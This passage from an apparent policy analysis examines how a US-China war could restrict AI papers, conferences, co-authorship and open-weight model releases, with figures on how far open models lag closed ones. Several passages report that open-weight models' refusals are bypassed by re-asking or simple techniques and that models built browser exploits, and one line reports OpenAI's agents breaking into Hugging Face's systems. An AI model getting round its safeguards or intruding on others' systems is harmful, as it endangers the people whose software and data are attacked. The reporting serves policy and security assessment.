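Officials could cover more models by lowering the two-trillion-parameter threshold. They could also move large models from the restricted list to the banned one. The catalogue allows either restriction or a ban where necessary to "safeguard national security, the public interest, or public morality", so the ministries would not need a new legal ground. Consultation normally takes months, but the timing of the October registration rule does not suggest that the ministries would wait for it in an emergency. China's Foreign Trade Law has also long allowed the state to take any necessary measures over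 technology trade in wartime.

If a war began before the ministries adopted the draft, they would have a registration rule but no stated power to refuse. This would probably make little difference. Webster has no doubt that the government can stop companies from releasing weights "through legal or other means". Only a few companies make the leading models, and the commerce ministry was already meeting several of them in June.

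Restricting papers would take more work, because the ministries would have to narrow the exemption for published research or order universities and companies to review manuscripts before submission. Most Chinese universities belong to the state, and Chinese courts do not overturn laws for restricting speech, so authors would have little hope of challenging the rules in court as an American could. But officials would need people able to judge thousands of manuscripts, because they could not sort training methods by parameter count.

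## Conferences and co-authorship between the United States and China

AI researchers in the United States and China present papers at the same conferences and sometimes write them together. In a war, either government could stop most of this collaboration without restricting what its own citizens publish at home. The US government tried to keep Soviet scientists away from open meetings in the early 1980s, and the policy that came out of the resulting dispute still protects much of the research at American universities.

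### Soviet scientists and American meetings

The American Vacuum Society was due to hold a small international meeting on bubble memory in California in February 1980, two months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Bubble memory stores data as tiny magnetised spots in a thin film, and it appealed to the military because it has no moving parts and keeps its contents when the power fails. The Commerce Department told the organisers that letting Soviet-bloc scientists hear the talks could count as exporting technology, so the organisers withdrew their invitations. The exclusion probably protected very little, because within a few years most companies had given up on bubble memory in favour of ordinary chips and disks, which were cheaper.

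In August 1982, shortly before an optics conference in San Diego, the Defense Department objected that authors had not cleared papers on work it had paid for. The authors withdrew about a hundred papers, so neither American nor foreign attendees could hear them.

By then the National Academy of Sciences had asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to find out how much open science was helping the Soviet Union. In the Corson report, published that September, the panel accepted that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of useful American technology, but found that very little of it came from universities or open scientific communication. Most came through spying, legal purchases and illegal sales. The finding deserves some weight because intelligence agencies had briefed the panel and had every reason to present their worst examples. But a stolen machine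 is easier to document than a useful conversation, so the panel may have missed some of what visitors learned.

The panel wanted the government to leave university research unrestricted unless a technology met four conditions. First, the technology had to be advancing quickly, with a short path from basic science to application. Second, it had to have direct military uses, or involve production methods with both military and civilian uses. Third, it had to offer the Soviet Union a significant military benefit soon. Fourth, the knowledge had to be available only from the United States or from friendly countries that guarded it equally well. AI in 2026 clearly meets the first two conditions and perhaps the third. Most of it fails the fourth because Chinese laboratories do the same kind of research, though a particular unpublished American method might meet it.

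### What the 1985 directive protects

President Reagan adopted much of this approach in September 1985, in a directive usually called NSDD-189. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and excludes proprietary research and industrial development. In the statement announcing it, the White House (1985) said the results should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government has to classify the work.

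Agencies should decide whether to classify research before they award the money, as COGR, an association of research universities, explained in 2001. If a federal agency gives a laboratory in Michigan an unclassified grant to study how models learn from fewer examples, then under the directive it should not later require approval of the papers or keep Chinese doctoral students off the project. The agency could have classified the work at the start, but the university would have needed secure rooms and staff with security clearances, and many universities would have turned down the grant. The directive discourages secrecy mainly by ruling out restrictions on papers and students, which are easier to impose than classification.

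The protection has gaps. An article from the 1980s, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, warned that the directive left the administration a loophole. The directive does allow other restrictions under statutes, including export law. Agencies have also ignored the policy. After the September 2001 attacks, more of them restricted what researchers could disclose about unclassified work, and in 2008 a senior Pentagon official had to tell the military to stop, according to FAS's *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*.

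A president could revoke the directive with a signature, because it is an instruction to federal agencies, not a law. Agencies could then write publication reviews and nationality limits into new grants. That would matter a good deal to universities but very little to OpenAI or Google, because the directive has never covered research that companies fund themselves. The exemption for fundamental research in the export regulations would remain in force until the Commerce Department changed it.

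### Four days in March 2026

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the largest of the three main machine learning conferences, is the best recent example of a conference restricting who can take part. The case involved neither classification nor export controls. A nonprofit foundation in California runs NeurIPS, so the conference has to obey American sanctions law even when it meets abroad, as it did in 2026, when its main venue was in Sydney.

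On Monday 23 March the foundation published its handbook for authors. In it, the foundation said that American law prohibited it from providing "services", including peer review, to people representing sanctioned institutions, and that it therefore could not accept their papers. The handbook linked to a Treasury search tool that covers several lists with very different effects. Americans may do almost no business with anyone on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. Another list, of companies linked to China's military, only stops Americans from trading those companies' securities.

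*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis written that week, explains that Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC were on the securities list, which is unrelated to reviewing papers. The handbook did not distinguish between the lists, so both companies appeared to be banned. A summary attached to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) added to the confusion by putting Huawei on the SDN list.

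On Wednesday the China Computer Federation, the country's main society for computer scientists, called on Chinese researchers not to submit or review papers. The call not to review was the greater threat in the short run, because the 2025 conference had needed more than 20,000 volunteer reviewers and over 1,600 area chairs, who supervise them. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026) counted at least six scholars who publicly turned down invitations to be area chairs. Some people with no connection to a sanctioned institution also refused to help, including Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore.

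On Thursday, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a government-affiliated federation of scientists and engineers, stopped taking applications for money to attend NeurIPS and said that papers accepted there in 2026 would no longer count as research achievements in its funding programmes. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) quotes CAST's complaint that the organisers had brought "political hegemony" into academic exchange. Reuters reported that CAST would still recognise the papers' academic impact if Chinese scholarly societies vouched for it.

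On Friday 27 March, NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, and changed the link so that the ban applied only to those on the SDN list. Earlier conferences had the same limit, according to Baptista, a Reuters reporter in Shanghai. The narrower ban still covered many Chinese entities, as Tang puts the number on the SDN list at about 873.

The boycott probably hurried the apology, but it worked because the foundation had gone beyond what the law required and could back down legally. If the Treasury put Tsinghua University on the SDN list in wartime, however, the foundation would risk penalties for reviewing a Tsinghua paper, no matter how many reviewers resigned in protest.

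It is unclear whether sanctions forbid peer review as a service. In 2004 the Treasury withdrew a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). In 2019 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers stopped Huawei employees from reviewing its papers, then lifted the ban after the Commerce Department explained that export rules did not require it. That explanation does not bind the Treasury, which enforces sanctions under a different law. A 2024 court settlement let sanctioned people speak at public conferences, but only under narrow conditions. The eligibility section of the current NeurIPS handbook (2026) is a single line referring authors to "U.S. State Department Guidelines", although the Treasury keeps the sanctions list.

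### Chinese participation after the apology

CAST did not change its position after the apology. Papers were due in May, and The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported that Chinese researchers were arguing over whether to submit any. A former area chair said many colleagues had decided not to because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. CAST and other national bodies had meanwhile asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those events more competitive.

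NeurIPS grew despite the boycott. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, count 7,896 papers in the main track and about 35,000 attendees across Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. The year before, the conference had 5,290 accepted papers and roughly 25,000 attendees, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics*. These figures are not broken down by country, so the Chinese share may still have fallen.

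Chinese institutions took part in NeurIPS 2026. The organisers invited Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy, to speak at the main venue on 8 December. NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) reports that no serving researcher from a mainland university or institute had given an invited talk there before. The organising committee included people from Peking University and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. NetEase's *刚刚，NeurIPS 2026最佳论文出炉！* (2026) lists one of the runners-up for best paper as having authors at a research institute in Shenzhen and at the University of Southern California. It was a theoretical paper, far removed from weapons, on how well a program can predict data that it has compressed imperfectly.

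Another conference that year suggests how Chinese researchers respond to official disapproval. The China Computer Federation had moved IJCAI, a long-established general AI conference, from its top category to the second, which can affect promotions at Chinese universities. IJCAI still received more than 4,000 Chinese submissions, over 60% of its total, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026). Many of those researchers may have started their papers before the change, and a lower ranking is milder than a call for a boycott. Even so, Chinese researchers probably did not abandon NeurIPS in large numbers after it apologised.

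Visas were more of an obstacle. China had 669 registrations for IJCAI in Bremen, Germany, two more than the host country, but Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants. Bo An, a senior organiser, said the consulate in Guangzhou had refused many visa applications. Germany was not in conflict with China and had no policy of excluding AI researchers.

### Counting joint papers

Will Knight, a reporter at Wired, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to search the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025 for co-authorship between the United States and China. He found 141 papers with authors at institutions in both countries, or 2.7%. For 2024 he found 134 out of 4,497, or 3.0%. The fall is so small that a few misread affiliations could explain it.

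Joint papers make up a larger share of each country's output than of the conference total, which also includes papers from everywhere else. If American and Chinese institutions each had authors on about 40% of the papers, a rough assumption, joint work made up around 7% of each country's total.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found about four times as many joint US-Chinese AI papers in 2021 as in 2010, but the number grew by only 2.1% in 2021, the slowest rise in the series. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025. They describe a network that Western countries led until about 2009, then a decade in which China rose and cooperation peaked, and from 2022 a split into separate clusters. Marina Zhang told The Wire China that the partnership in AI peaked in 2019. The number of joint papers can keep growing while their share falls, since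 both countries publish far more than they used to.

These counts depend on the affiliations that authors list, so they can overstate or understate collaboration between the two countries. A Chinese citizen with a post at Stanford counts as American, so a paper she writes with a Stanford colleague does not count as joint. A paper by a single student can count as joint if he lists both Tsinghua and an American company where he spent the summer. Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing can be classed as Chinese by its address or American by its owner. Zhang and colleagues used the Web of Science, a database that covers conferences less thoroughly than journals, a drawback in a field that publishes mostly at conferences.

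Sources disagree on the size of China's contribution. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* puts mainland institutions at 12% to 15% of accepted papers. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), of the research tool AI World, examined the affiliations on every accepted paper for 2025, and The Wire China reports from their data that China had overtaken the United States. Tsinghua ranked first among all institutions and Google second. The 12% to 15% estimate looks too low to be consistent with a Chinese lead, and may reflect only the best-known universities.

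Author lists don't show much of the exchange between American and Chinese researchers. Knight found that 63 papers with American authors used Alibaba's Qwen models and 106 with Chinese authors used Meta's Llama models, so researchers often build on work by people they have never met. Researchers who moved between countries are a more important connection, and the 141 joint papers are minor by comparison. The Economist estimated that about half of the papers at NeurIPS in 2025 had at least one author who had studied in China, wherever that person worked by then.

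### Whether joint papers have more influence

AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024), in *China and the U.S. Produce More Impactful AI Research When Collaborating Together*, analysed more than five million AI papers. They found that joint US-Chinese papers had more impact than similar papers from only one of the two countries throughout the study period, which began in 2000. They also found that joint papers were fairly rare, and that researchers who moved between the countries often kept working with people in the country they had left.

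The difficulty is selection, because researchers do not choose their foreign co-authors at random. A professor in Boston who puts up with late-night calls and questions from the university's security office to work with someone in Beijing probably has a promising project and an unusually good partner. Matching can only adjust for differences that appear in the data, which do not include how promising an idea was before anyone tried it. Citations also reflect how many people have heard of a paper. A paper with authors in two countries has two sets of colleagues to cite it, so it might gain more citations even if it were no better.

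Partnerships broken by something unrelated to the quality of the work would provide more convincing evidence. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research, began investigating grant holders over undisclosed ties to China. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared scientists who had previously worked with co-authors in China to scientists whose foreign co-authors were in other countries. The output of those with Chinese partners fell relative to that of the others, and the drop was larger when the measure took the papers' impact into account.

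This comparison is less open to the selection problem because it follows the same scientists before and after the change. Its weakness is that an investigation, besides ending a partnership, frightens scientists, takes up their time and may lose them their funding. Medical laboratories also exchange samples and share large experiments, while two AI researchers may need little more than a shared folder and enough computing time. The study makes it more plausible that cutting ties harms American research, but applying its figures to AI would be rash.

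Losing the joint papers alone would not slow the field much. If each of the 141 joint papers had 50% more influence than the same researchers' separate work would have had, replacing them all with separate papers would have reduced the total influence of the 2025 conference by about 1.3%. Keeping Chinese students out of American laboratories could cause a loss many times larger, which would build up over several years.

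### What would stop in a war

Travel would stop first. The United States could refuse entry to Chinese citizens, and China, which already requires some leading AI specialists to get permission to go abroad, could stop granting it. Meeting in a neutral country would get around an American entry ban but not a Chinese exit ban.

Formal submissions from China would probably stop soon afterwards. If the Treasury added China's main universities to its Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, NeurIPS would have to turn away their papers wherever it met. American nonprofits also run the other two leading machine learning conferences, ICML and ICLR, so the same order would bar them from all three. Chinese authors could send their work to domestic conferences, which the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) was already promoting in peacetime.

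New joint papers would become legally dangerous for Americans even if peer review survived. According to Caixin Global, the Treasury's position in 2004 was that publishers may do ordinary review and copyediting, but that rewriting a sanctioned party's paper or writing one with them could be a prohibited service. An American professor halfway through a project with a colleague at a sanctioned university would have to apply for a licence or drop the project, and most would drop it long before a lawyer told them to. In 2026, with no war, Ren Mengye of New York University said people worried about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a leading public university said it had become very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University.

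Researchers in each country would still read the other's papers, since Washington could not keep preprints from readers in Shanghai without keeping them from Americans too. American sanctions law exempts informational materials, so Americans could go on downloading Chinese papers. Beijing could block foreign websites or forbid its researchers to post, but a paper that reached one reader in Singapore would soon spread to other readers. AI researchers would be better off in this respect than the physicists of the 1940s, who depended on printed journals shipped across an ocean.

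But preprints would be less useful than they are now. Readers could not easily ask the authors why an experiment failed for them. Fewer foreign reviewers would check the claims, so more mistakes would survive. Chinese authors write in English largely because international conferences require it, and those who published only at home might stop, though translation software has made this less of a problem. The exchange would last only as long as people on both sides kept posting, and wartime recruitment alone would reduce the number of papers, as it did in nuclear physics.

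Some researchers have proposed moving NeurIPS out of American jurisdiction. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called that the natural solution. RISC-V, an organisation that maintains an open standard for computer chips, set a precedent in 2020 when it moved its legal home to Switzerland because members worried about American trade restrictions. A Swiss foundation could accept a paper from Tsinghua during a war, provided Switzerland had not imposed sanctions of its own. But the conference's American reviewers and corporate sponsors would still be subject to American law. Moving would be easier before a war than during one, and researchers might need the new arrangement long after it ended, since the Allied boycott of German scientists outlasted the First World War by years.

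## How far open-weight models lag and what a release freeze would change

Researchers who can no longer meet or write papers together can still build on each other's models, as long as someone keeps publishing the weights. At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones by one measure, and as much as seven months behind by others, partly because the measures test different skills. If every developer then stopped releasing weights, the three-month gap would grow to about fifteen months within a year.

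### How Epoch AI and Raschka measure the lag

Measuring how far open-weight models lag requires a common scale for models released at different times. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number called the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

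The estimated lag depends heavily on when an open model counts as having caught up with a closed one. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It treated an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

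Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a simpler method. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, led the open-weight models with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

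The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind 29 days later. A figure for the day of release will therefore usually be lower than an average over several months.

### Why the choice of test matters

Cybersecurity tests tend to show a larger gap. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far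 as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI gives this second result less weight because it has fewer simulations of this kind.

In AISI's tests of models from 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The improvement may not have lasted, because in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 matched only models from before those jumps. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, with the best closed models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index and found a gap of six to seven months.

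The lag can disappear on a single benchmark. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws. That put it ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Epoch AI thinks a plausible reason is that their developers tune them harder to the public tests. If so, the four-month average understates the lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists another finding that also suggests this: in September 2026, open-weight models were about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture, a skill few developers are likely to have trained for.

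Earlier estimates also disagreed. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the frontier when it came out in July 2024. SemiAnalysis, averaging four benchmarks, found that the same model was only then closing the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had released in 2023. A lag of three to six months seems a fair estimate for everyday use in late 2026, though six or seven months is safer for hacking or unfamiliar tasks.

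### Unreleased models and distillation

These estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. Leading developers sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so they may have reached Kimi's level well before September. Outsiders can learn little about how far ahead the unreleased models are. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, got unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence might help other developers.

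A war could make the measured lag much less reliable. If the American companies supplied new models only to the military while Moonshot continued to publish weights, a new Kimi model might match the last publicly available closed model within months. The measured lag would then disappear, even if the real gap had grown.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a closed model's answers, can also make the lag misleading, because the developer can follow quickly only while it has access to those answers. If Washington cut off foreign users in a war, Chinese open-weight models might fall further behind even if Beijing let companies keep releasing them. The size of this effect would depend on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation, which outsiders can't measure. American companies were already trying to prevent distillation. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, lists posts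 on defences against it that Anthropic published in October and OpenAI in November.

Closed developers may also gain an advantage that others can't easily copy through distillation. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies training directly on users' feedback as the first clear technical area in which closed laboratories could dominate. A company that serves its own model can see where users correct it, but a developer learns nothing when people run a downloaded copy on their own computers.

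### A year without new open weights

Raschka's figures can be used to work out what would happen if a freeze on open-weight releases began on 3 December 2026, while closed models kept improving and reaching the public as before.

If only Chinese developers stopped, the best new open model would come from Amazon and would be six months behind closed models instead of three. Users could still run Kimi, so they would not feel the full difference at once. Closed models took 84 days to get from Ergo's level to Kimi's. If American open-weight developers improved at the same pace, they would overtake Kimi after about twelve weeks. Over that period, the lag of the best available open model would rise from three months to six, and it would then stay at six.

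If only American developers stopped releasing open weights, the lag would not change, because the best open-weight model, Kimi, is Chinese. If all developers stopped, Kimi would remain the best open model, and its lag would grow from 93 days to 458 days, or about fifteen months, after a year.

METR's time horizon gives a rough measure of a fifteen-month gap. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, fifteen months allows about 4.2 doublings, or roughly an 18-fold increase. After a year-long freeze, the best closed model could therefore complete tasks about 18 times as long as the best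 open one could.

| Who stops releasing weights | Lag after three months | Lag after a year | Closed models' task length, as a multiple of open models', after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 months | 3 months | About 2 |
| American developers only | 3 months | 3 months | About 2 |
| Chinese developers only | 6 months | 6 months | About 3 |
| Everyone | 6 months | 15 months | About 18 |

In November 2026 the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours. A model three months behind would have a time horizon of about 15 hours, or two working days. If everyone stopped releasing weights and time horizons kept doubling at the same rate, closed models would handle tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by December 2027, while open models would still be at about 15 hours.

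This conversion is very rough. Kimi's three-month lag comes from a different index and may not be the same on METR's tasks. Long time horizons are also hard to measure because testers have few tasks that long. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours on an earlier set of tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

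The doubling time matters even more. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimated 5.5 months for closed models from METR's earlier data, which would reduce the 18-fold difference to sevenfold. But progress may be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

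A war could speed up or slow down progress on closed models. If a chip shortage halved the speed of that progress from the day the freeze began, the difference in task length after a year would be about sixfold. The lag would still be fifteen months by Raschka's method, because he counts the days since a closed model first reached Kimi's level, regardless of how much closed models have improved since. Months of lag would therefore be a less reliable measure of differences in ability during a freeze than in normal times.

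Companies could still improve the frozen models by retraining their copies, connecting them to better software or running them for longer on each problem. A good engineering team might close several months of the gap on a task it knew well. But closed developers would be making the same improvements to newer models, and under a strict freeze nobody could publish a retrained copy for others to use.

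A freeze would widen the gap between people who can use the newest closed models and everyone else, in China as well as in America. The gap between the two countries would not be fifteen months, because Chinese laboratories could go on training models and keep the weights private. In a separate comparison of the two countries, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

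### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, strengthen the safeguards and withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable in June. A downloaded model works without contacting its developer. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights, could delete its copy of Kimi, but anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep using and sharing it.

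Users with the weights can also undo much of a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse requests for, say, a working computer virus. AISI notes that this is often easy. It isn't always necessary, either. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

A government could forbid companies to use a particular model and order cloud providers not to run it. This would work fairly well against the largest models, which need expensive servers, but a hospital or university would be much more likely to obey than a criminal group with its own hardware. The rule could not stop people from running smaller models, because they already have many of them on their own machines. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

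### Who would lose what

Academic researchers would keep the models they have but could not study the newest ones in the same way. Some safety research requires access to the weights, including part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team. A year into a freeze, such teams would be examining models fifteen months old, and their findings might not hold for the closed models people were using. Closed developers could let outside researchers work with their weights under supervision, but would then choose who got access.

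Smaller companies would lose less at first. In a developer survey reported by Mozilla, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Mozilla campaigns for open source and so has an interest in the result, but open models are also heavily used on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Eight of its ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. A company that uses one of them to sort invoices could keep using the same copy for years, but one that sells a programming assistant would soon lose customers to rivals with access to newer closed models.

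Prices might also rise, because closed developers would have less reason to cut them if their cheaper competitors stopped improving. AISI estimates that one long run of its network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

Governments without their own models would face a harder choice, between an open model they had already downloaded and a closed American or Chinese service. No foreign company could change the downloaded model or take it away, but it would become more outdated as the freeze went on. Foreigners could lose access to a closed service quickly, as the June order showed. Many governments would probably use both, keeping the old model for work that must not stop. Some could also turn to developers in third countries, if those developers continued to publish.

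The closed laboratories would gain customers from a freeze but lose the chance to examine rivals' new open models and copy what works. The American and British governments would lose the chance to test new Chinese models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability in September 2026, and Britain's AISI has tested several Chinese models. If Beijing stopped the releases during a war, the American government would have to learn about new Chinese models from spies or from the models' effects.

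### The argument over restricting open weights

The main security argument for a freeze is that an open release gives attackers a capability that nobody can take back. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 for Anthropic. They found that it could build complete attacks on software without human help, and simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which may be a reason to discount its comparison, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

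The makers of the Firefox browser publish the code for a security fix before all their users receive the update. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes to the flaws they repaired, and built working attacks on six versions of the browser. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the cost at about $1,000 each. This was a controlled test, but in August Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found that someone used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

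The lag gives defenders time to prepare. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to anyone. A freeze would lengthen that head start, which could matter a great deal to a power company that takes a year to replace its software.

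Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) is the best-known case against restrictions. More than 200 companies and other organisations signed it, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, but not Anthropic. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that letting more people examine a model means more people will find and fix its flaws. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since someone could steal or misuse those too, and that early restrictions could drive innovation overseas.

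The signatories also defend distillation as a common way to improve and test models. They want the law to target unlawful copying of closed models rather than broadly limit the technique. OpenAI signed, yet a few months later it was working on defences against distillation.

The letter contains no data, and many of its signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that people use with open models. But some evidence supports its point about defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital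 cannot.

Both have a point, since Hugging Face employs skilled engineers and most hospitals do not. Selected defenders can get closed models through schemes like Anthropic's, but in a war a small company in a neutral country would probably be left out. The security case for stopping releases is strongest for the few models that can carry out serious attacks, and there is little reason to extend it to models that translate documents or help with homework.

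Washington has not restricted open weights in peacetime. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework does not seem to cover open models. A war would strengthen the case for restrictions, and the American and Chinese governments could both impose them quickly. But an American freeze alone would deny the Chinese military very little as long as China's open models were better than America's. It would mainly hurt American developers and the people who prefer their models to Chinese ones. A Chinese freeze would deny more to criminals and smaller states, though they would still have the models they had already downloaded.

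Governments could get part of the security benefit by delaying releases instead of freezing them. If every developer had to wait an extra six months before releasing weights, the lag would rise from three months to about nine and then stop growing. Defenders would have longer to repair their systems, and researchers and small companies would still get new models. During a war, officials might find even nine months too short for a model that can break into power stations, but they could delay that model longer without holding back the others.

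## Whether labs in Europe and other third countries would keep publishing

If the United States and China both stopped their developers from releasing weights, new open-weight models could come only from labs in other countries. Mistral, in Paris, was the closest of these to the frontier in late 2026. It trains on American chips, and many of the other labs start from open-weight models released by American or Chinese companies.

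### Mistral and the national projects

Mistral released the weights of its latest model, Mistral Large 4, on 29 October 2026. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. That matched China's GLM-5.3 but was well behind Anthropic's closed Mythos 5.1, which scored 60.9%. On an independent index of how well models find and fix security flaws, Large 4 scored 51%, while two Chinese open-weight models scored 56% and 57%. Mistral published these security scores with the weights, and they do not support the claim by Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, that Large 4 is the best open-weight model for cybersecurity.

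Before Mistral Large 4 came out, the European think tank CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* put Mistral six to twelve months behind the leading American and Chinese systems. It now seems fair to guess that the company is six months behind the best closed models, at least for coding.

Mistral says it trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. No American cloud company can switch those chips off, but Mistral would still need Nvidia for its next ones. Nvidia and several American venture capital funds also own shares in Mistral.

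Governments back many of the other open models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) counted 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China as of January 2026. Of these, 43 had released their weights or said they would, and only three were clearly closed. One of the open models is Switzerland's Apertus, which two universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. It is more open than Mistral's models, because its developers also published their code and documented the training data. But its largest version has 70 billion parameters, compared with Large 4's trillion, and does not compete with the best closed models.

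Many of these projects depend on other developers' models. Of the 40 that disclosed how they built their models, 23 started from someone else's weights. Some used several base models, making 36 uses in all. Mistral supplied the base model for seven of these uses, American developers for 23 (most often Meta's Llama), and Alibaba's Qwen was used for five. A freeze by both belligerents would therefore cut off new versions of the models behind 28 of the 36 uses.

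The Gulf states and Singapore have relied on both American and Chinese technology. Researchers in the United Arab Emirates built K2-Think, an open reasoning model released in September 2025, on China's Qwen 2.5. Chatham House points out that the country also depends on Nvidia and OpenAI for Stargate UAE, a giant data centre. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM uses Meta's Llama, and Singapore's national programme now builds on Qwen.

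Japan and South Korea are training models from scratch and aiming to reach the frontier. In South Korea, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage released weights around the start of 2026. Canada's Cohere has published several models, some under licences that forbid commercial use. Britain's strongest laboratory, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014, so it would probably follow American rules whatever the British government decided.

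### What the belligerents could do to them

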